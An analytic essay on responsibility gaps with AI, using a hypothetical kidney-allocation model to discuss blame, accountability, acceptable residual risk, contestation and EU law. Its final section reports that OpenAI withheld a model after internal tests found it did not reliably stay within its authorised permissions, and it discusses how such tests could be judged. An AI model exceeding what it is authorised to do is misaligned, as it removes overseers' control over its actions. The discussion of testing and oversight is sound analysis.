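Blame is only one kind of responsibility. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds and argue that AI can leave a gap in each.

| Kind of responsibility | What it asks of people | How it could fail patient A |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | To take the blame for wrongdoing that they intended, foresaw or could control | Everybody involved has a legitimate excuse |
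| Moral accountability | To explain their reasons to one another | The doctor cannot tell A's sister why the model preferred B |
| Public accountability | To explain a public body's decisions to a public forum | The hospital bought the model from a company that keeps its workings secret |
| Active responsibility | To prevent harm and promote shared goals | The engineers think that fairness to patients is somebody else's job |

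Large organisations made it difficult to find a culprit long before learning machines did, because many people each contribute a little to the result. Kroll gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself in 1996 after a software routine crashed 37 seconds into the flight, with direct losses of about $370 million. Several groups, including the programmers, test engineers and project managers, could have exposed the fault beforehand, but each concentrated on its own part of the project. The inquiry spread responsibility among them and held no individual directly responsible. Kroll doesn't think this was necessarily a failure of accountability, since the European Space Agency was responsible for the accident and engineering practices changed significantly afterwards. A hospital could answer for its kidney model in the same way, even if none of its staff deserved blame.

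A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. Software that explains the model's scores might help the doctor talk to A's sister, but it would not give her anyone to blame. A payment to the family would not tell them why A lost the kidney. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise the hope that a new technical tool or legal rule alone will be enough.

Failures of active responsibility can begin long before any patient is harmed. Some people don't see their obligation, like the manager Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine, who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that its effects on privacy or well-being are not her concern. Others see the obligation but can't meet it, such as soldiers who know the law of war but lack training on a new weapon or can't resist pressure from their superiors. An engineer who notices that the kidney model ignores waiting time but has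 no power to delay its launch is in the second group, and a course in ethics would do little to help her.

### Does somebody have to be blamed?

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but thinks we need not worry much about them. As Champagne (2025) reports in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Königs points out that people whose carelessness or malice led to harm are still to blame, however independently the machine acted, so a gap can remain only where everyone took proper care.

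Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. He also argues that blame discourages people from causing harm, so being unable to assign it must be a loss. The deterrence argument is better, because defining a responsibility gap as bad doesn't show that patients are worse off. But if everyone took proper care, it is unclear what further blame would have deterred. Champagne is also discussing machines that are autonomous in a strict sense close to free will, which he says nobody has built yet. A model that ranks patients by scores its engineers trained it to produce is not such a machine, so his argument does not excuse the engineers.

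The philosophers Simpson and Müller compare AI with bridges, according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. They note that bridges sometimes collapse through no one's fault, which society accepts if the builders took all reasonable precautions. On this view, we should reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person as far as is technologically feasible, and then accept the blameless accidents that remain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes we know what reasonable care is. Engineers have agreed standards for bridges, but people still disagree about what the standards for AI should be. If no one knows how much testing a kidney model needs, it is hard to judge whether its builders did enough.

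Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, either no one is to blame for the harm, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

Part of this dispute is about what responsibility should mean. If it requires control over the particular outcome, nobody was responsible for A losing the kidney, but the hospital was if it requires only control over whether and how to use a risky model. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept defective and proposes splitting it in two, one for problems of knowledge and one for problems of control. The split would help A's family more than a general verdict on whether gaps exist, because they could ask separately what the hospital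 could have known and what it could have changed.

People can also accept responsibility that nobody could force on them. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes that those involved with opaque medical systems voluntarily take on some responsibility for outcomes for which they are not strictly blameworthy. A hospital director might apologise to A's family, explain what happened and promise to review the case. That would be decent, and many families would value it, but A would have no claim on a director who refused. The wrong person may also end up accepting responsibility. Kroll notes that people often blame accidents with autonomous systems on "human error" even when the human had little meaningful control. A junior doctor who has two minutes to approve each ranking could easily be blamed in this way.

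### Punishing a program

Holding the model itself responsible would require much more than a record of what it did. Philosophers usually reserve moral responsibility for agents who can tell right from wrong and choose their actions accordingly. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) cites Himma's argument that building such an agent would take something akin to artificial consciousness. Champagne adds that we have no way to deter a machine that feels no pain and does not care what others think.

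Retraining or withdrawing the model may serve some of the purposes of blame. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, blame gives people a reason to take more care, helps victims get compensation, and gives their resentment a legitimate target. Retraining may prevent the same mistake, which is perhaps the most important of these aims for future patients. Withdrawing the model costs its maker money, so it may also make the company more careful, though that incentive acts on people rather than the model. Neither measure compensates A's family. They might be glad to see the model withdrawn, but withdrawal is not an admission that somebody treated A badly.

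Van Lier and colleagues compare responsibility for robots to responsibility for animals. When a dog is aggressive, an agency can take it away without deciding that the dog is guilty, and an owner who breaks the rules can lose a licence. They want similar arrangements for robots, including a team that removes faulty machines and insurance that pays for the harm. This seems sensible because it protects people from the machines and pays for damage, while reserving judgement and punishment for human conduct.

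### How much misalignment is acceptable?

If some harm is blameless and unavoidable, people need to decide how much of it to tolerate. Van Lier and colleagues think this is the right question for alignment as a whole. They argue that full alignment is impossible for four reasons. No authority that chooses the values can represent everybody. A short list of values leaves too much open, while a long one contains conflicts. Values change over time. Engineers may also be unable to teach a machine all the exceptions and background assumptions that people rely on. These reasons make complete success very unlikely wherever a system serves many people, though they don't prove it impossible.

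They compare the problem with building a playground. Some children will fall whatever the designers do, so the designers limit the height of a fall and soften the ground. The risk that remains after such measures is called residual risk, and van Lier and colleagues hold that it is acceptable only under three conditions:

- It is limited. This depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether small harms could add up.
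- It is justified. This depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress.
- The assessment is open to revision. Hotter summers, for example, have led to children burning themselves on playground equipment that was once safe.

Suppose a hospital allocates 200 kidneys a year and the model departs from people's informed judgement in 5% of cases. Ten patients then miss out on a kidney they would otherwise have received. If the hospital uses the scores only to break ties, and 40 of the 200 decisions are ties, the same error rate affects two patients. Restricting the model to ties harms fewer people, but the harm to each of them is just as serious, and a kidney can't be reassigned once it has been transplanted.

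Van Lier and colleagues say that a low probability does not make an irreversible harm acceptable. Read strictly, this would rule out every way of allocating kidneys, including leaving the decision to doctors alone, because some patients always go without. Applying the condition therefore requires comparing the model with the alternatives. If the old rules would have misallocated 15 kidneys and the model misallocates ten, the model limits the harm better, but the hospital would still have to justify using it to the ten patients who lost out.

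Those ten may not be a random selection. If people who have waited more than five years make up 10% of the list but account for five of the ten, they bear five times their share of the risk. Van Lier and colleagues draw on Taebi's distinction between a technology that people accept and one that is ethically acceptable, since people may accept a risk only because they lack information or alternatives. Patients who stay on the hospital's list have not shown that they approve of its model, because most of them have nowhere else to go.

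Openness to revision is easier to arrange. The hospital could first have the model score patients without acting on the scores, then use the scores to break ties, and stop if the results were bad. Van Lier and colleagues recommend a similar gradual introduction, with a group of experts who can approve a use, reject it, or send the system back for more work. But revision can't help patients who die before it happens, so it doesn't replace limiting the harm in advance.

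The three conditions work best when people agree about what counts as a failure, as everyone does about a broken arm. In the kidney case, Omar would count the choice of B as a failure and Ruth, after reflection, would not. The hospital has to choose between their standards before it can say whether the model failed five, ten or 20 patients. Van Lier and colleagues leave such choices to experts and stakeholders, which brings back their own question of who has the authority to choose. Their framework concerns robots that keep learning, and they leave its use for systems based on language models to later work. Its main contribution here is the question of who bears the remaining risk, which an average error rate conceals.

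### What patient A would need

Contestation is a formal chance for affected people to challenge a decision and have it changed. Lechterman calls the lack of ways to appeal against algorithmic decisions and obtain redress a glaring source of injustice. Contestation can also improve the model. Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *How to gain control and influence algorithms*, argue that designers can't know in advance every reason that will be relevant, even if they consult the people concerned. They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon.

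The robot's designers had not made it account for the bomb's location. Kuilman and colleagues want people to be able to contest a system throughout its life, because objections can reveal omissions like this. They also insist that these objections lead to real changes. For a kidney model, the missing fact might be that patient A joined the list two years late because a clinic lost the referral.

To challenge the ranking, A would first have to know that a model had ranked the patients, which details about A it used, and how much each one mattered. Suppose each year on dialysis adds 0.10 to a patient's score, and a clerk entered A's six years as one. Correcting the record adds 0.50 to A's score, which moves A from 0.40 behind B to 0.10 ahead. This is the easiest kind of challenge, because A needs only a document and someone with authority to change the entry.

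The lost referral is harder to resolve because the model doesn't account for it. A reviewer would have to decide whether those two years should count and, if so, apply the same rule to everyone whose referral went missing. Otherwise, allowing challenges would favour patients with the energy or education to complain.

A might also accept all the facts but argue that a year of waiting should count for more. Nobody can settle that within one patient's appeal, because changing the weight would move other people up and down the list, including B, who should also have a say. A would need a forum that can change the rule.

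Timing matters in all three cases. A donated kidney keeps for only a day or two, so an appeal after the surgeons have chosen a recipient comes too late. Patients would need to see and challenge their scores while they wait.

### What the law reaches

European law gives A only part of this. The EU's AI Act (2024) has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for systems with high-risk uses. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. If a widely used model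 valued the lives of some nationalities less than those of others, the Commission could perhaps treat that as a systemic risk. These powers could apply to a difference in values, but only one with very wide effects, so a single hospital's ranking of A and B would hardly qualify.

The duties for high-risk systems would matter more to A, but they apply later. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 9(5) of the AI Act will require providers to ensure that the residual risk is judged acceptable, though the Act does not fully determine how to make that judgement, as van Lier and colleagues point out. For many uses the Act lists as high-risk, people seriously affected by a decision will also have a right to a clear explanation of the system's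 role. These duties are mainly procedural, so A could learn why B came first without gaining any right to a different order.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, lets people contest certain decisions and ask for a human to intervene, but only if those decisions were based solely on automated processing. This right wouldn't help A if a doctor had made a genuine choice after looking at the scores.

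The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) addresses Matthias's problem more directly than any other law. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Victims of a defective product don't have to prove fault. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

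But the Directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of some data. Discrimination alone is not enough, and neither is financial loss, so the executive on the 34th floor would get nothing. A's family would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused A's death. If the model worked as its designers intended and gave more weight to years of life than to waiting, a court might well find no defect.

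An audit law such as Illinois's deals with procedure. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and kept honest records, but can't call the model's preference for B a fault unless a law, a contract or the developer's own policy specifies what the model should prefer.

### The release that OpenAI withheld

Developers can also act before anyone is harmed. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in the company's own tests. OpenAI had gone ahead with GPT-4o despite its testers' unease, but this time it let a bad result stop a release, as active responsibility requires.

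These tests also set a fairly modest standard. A tester can often tell whether a model exceeded its permissions without knowing whether its aims were good. A kidney model that altered a patient's record without permission would fail such a test even if the change sent the kidney to the right person, while a model that ranked patients by a terrible rule would pass if it stayed within its permissions.

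Outsiders could easily check that OpenAI did not release the model publicly. To judge whether OpenAI was right to withhold it, they would need to know what tasks the model was given, what counted as authorised, how often it failed, and what failure rate the company would have accepted. They would also need to know the number of trials, because three failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Ideally, independent testers could access the model and repeat the tests with their own tasks.

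Without that access, the public can't tell whether a company delayed a model because of a strict safety standard or because the delay suited it for other reasons, or how often it saw similar results and released a model anyway. Staff may also still be using a model that the company withholds from the public. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to those that providers place on the EU market, so the Commission may have no power to inspect one that a company keeps for itself.
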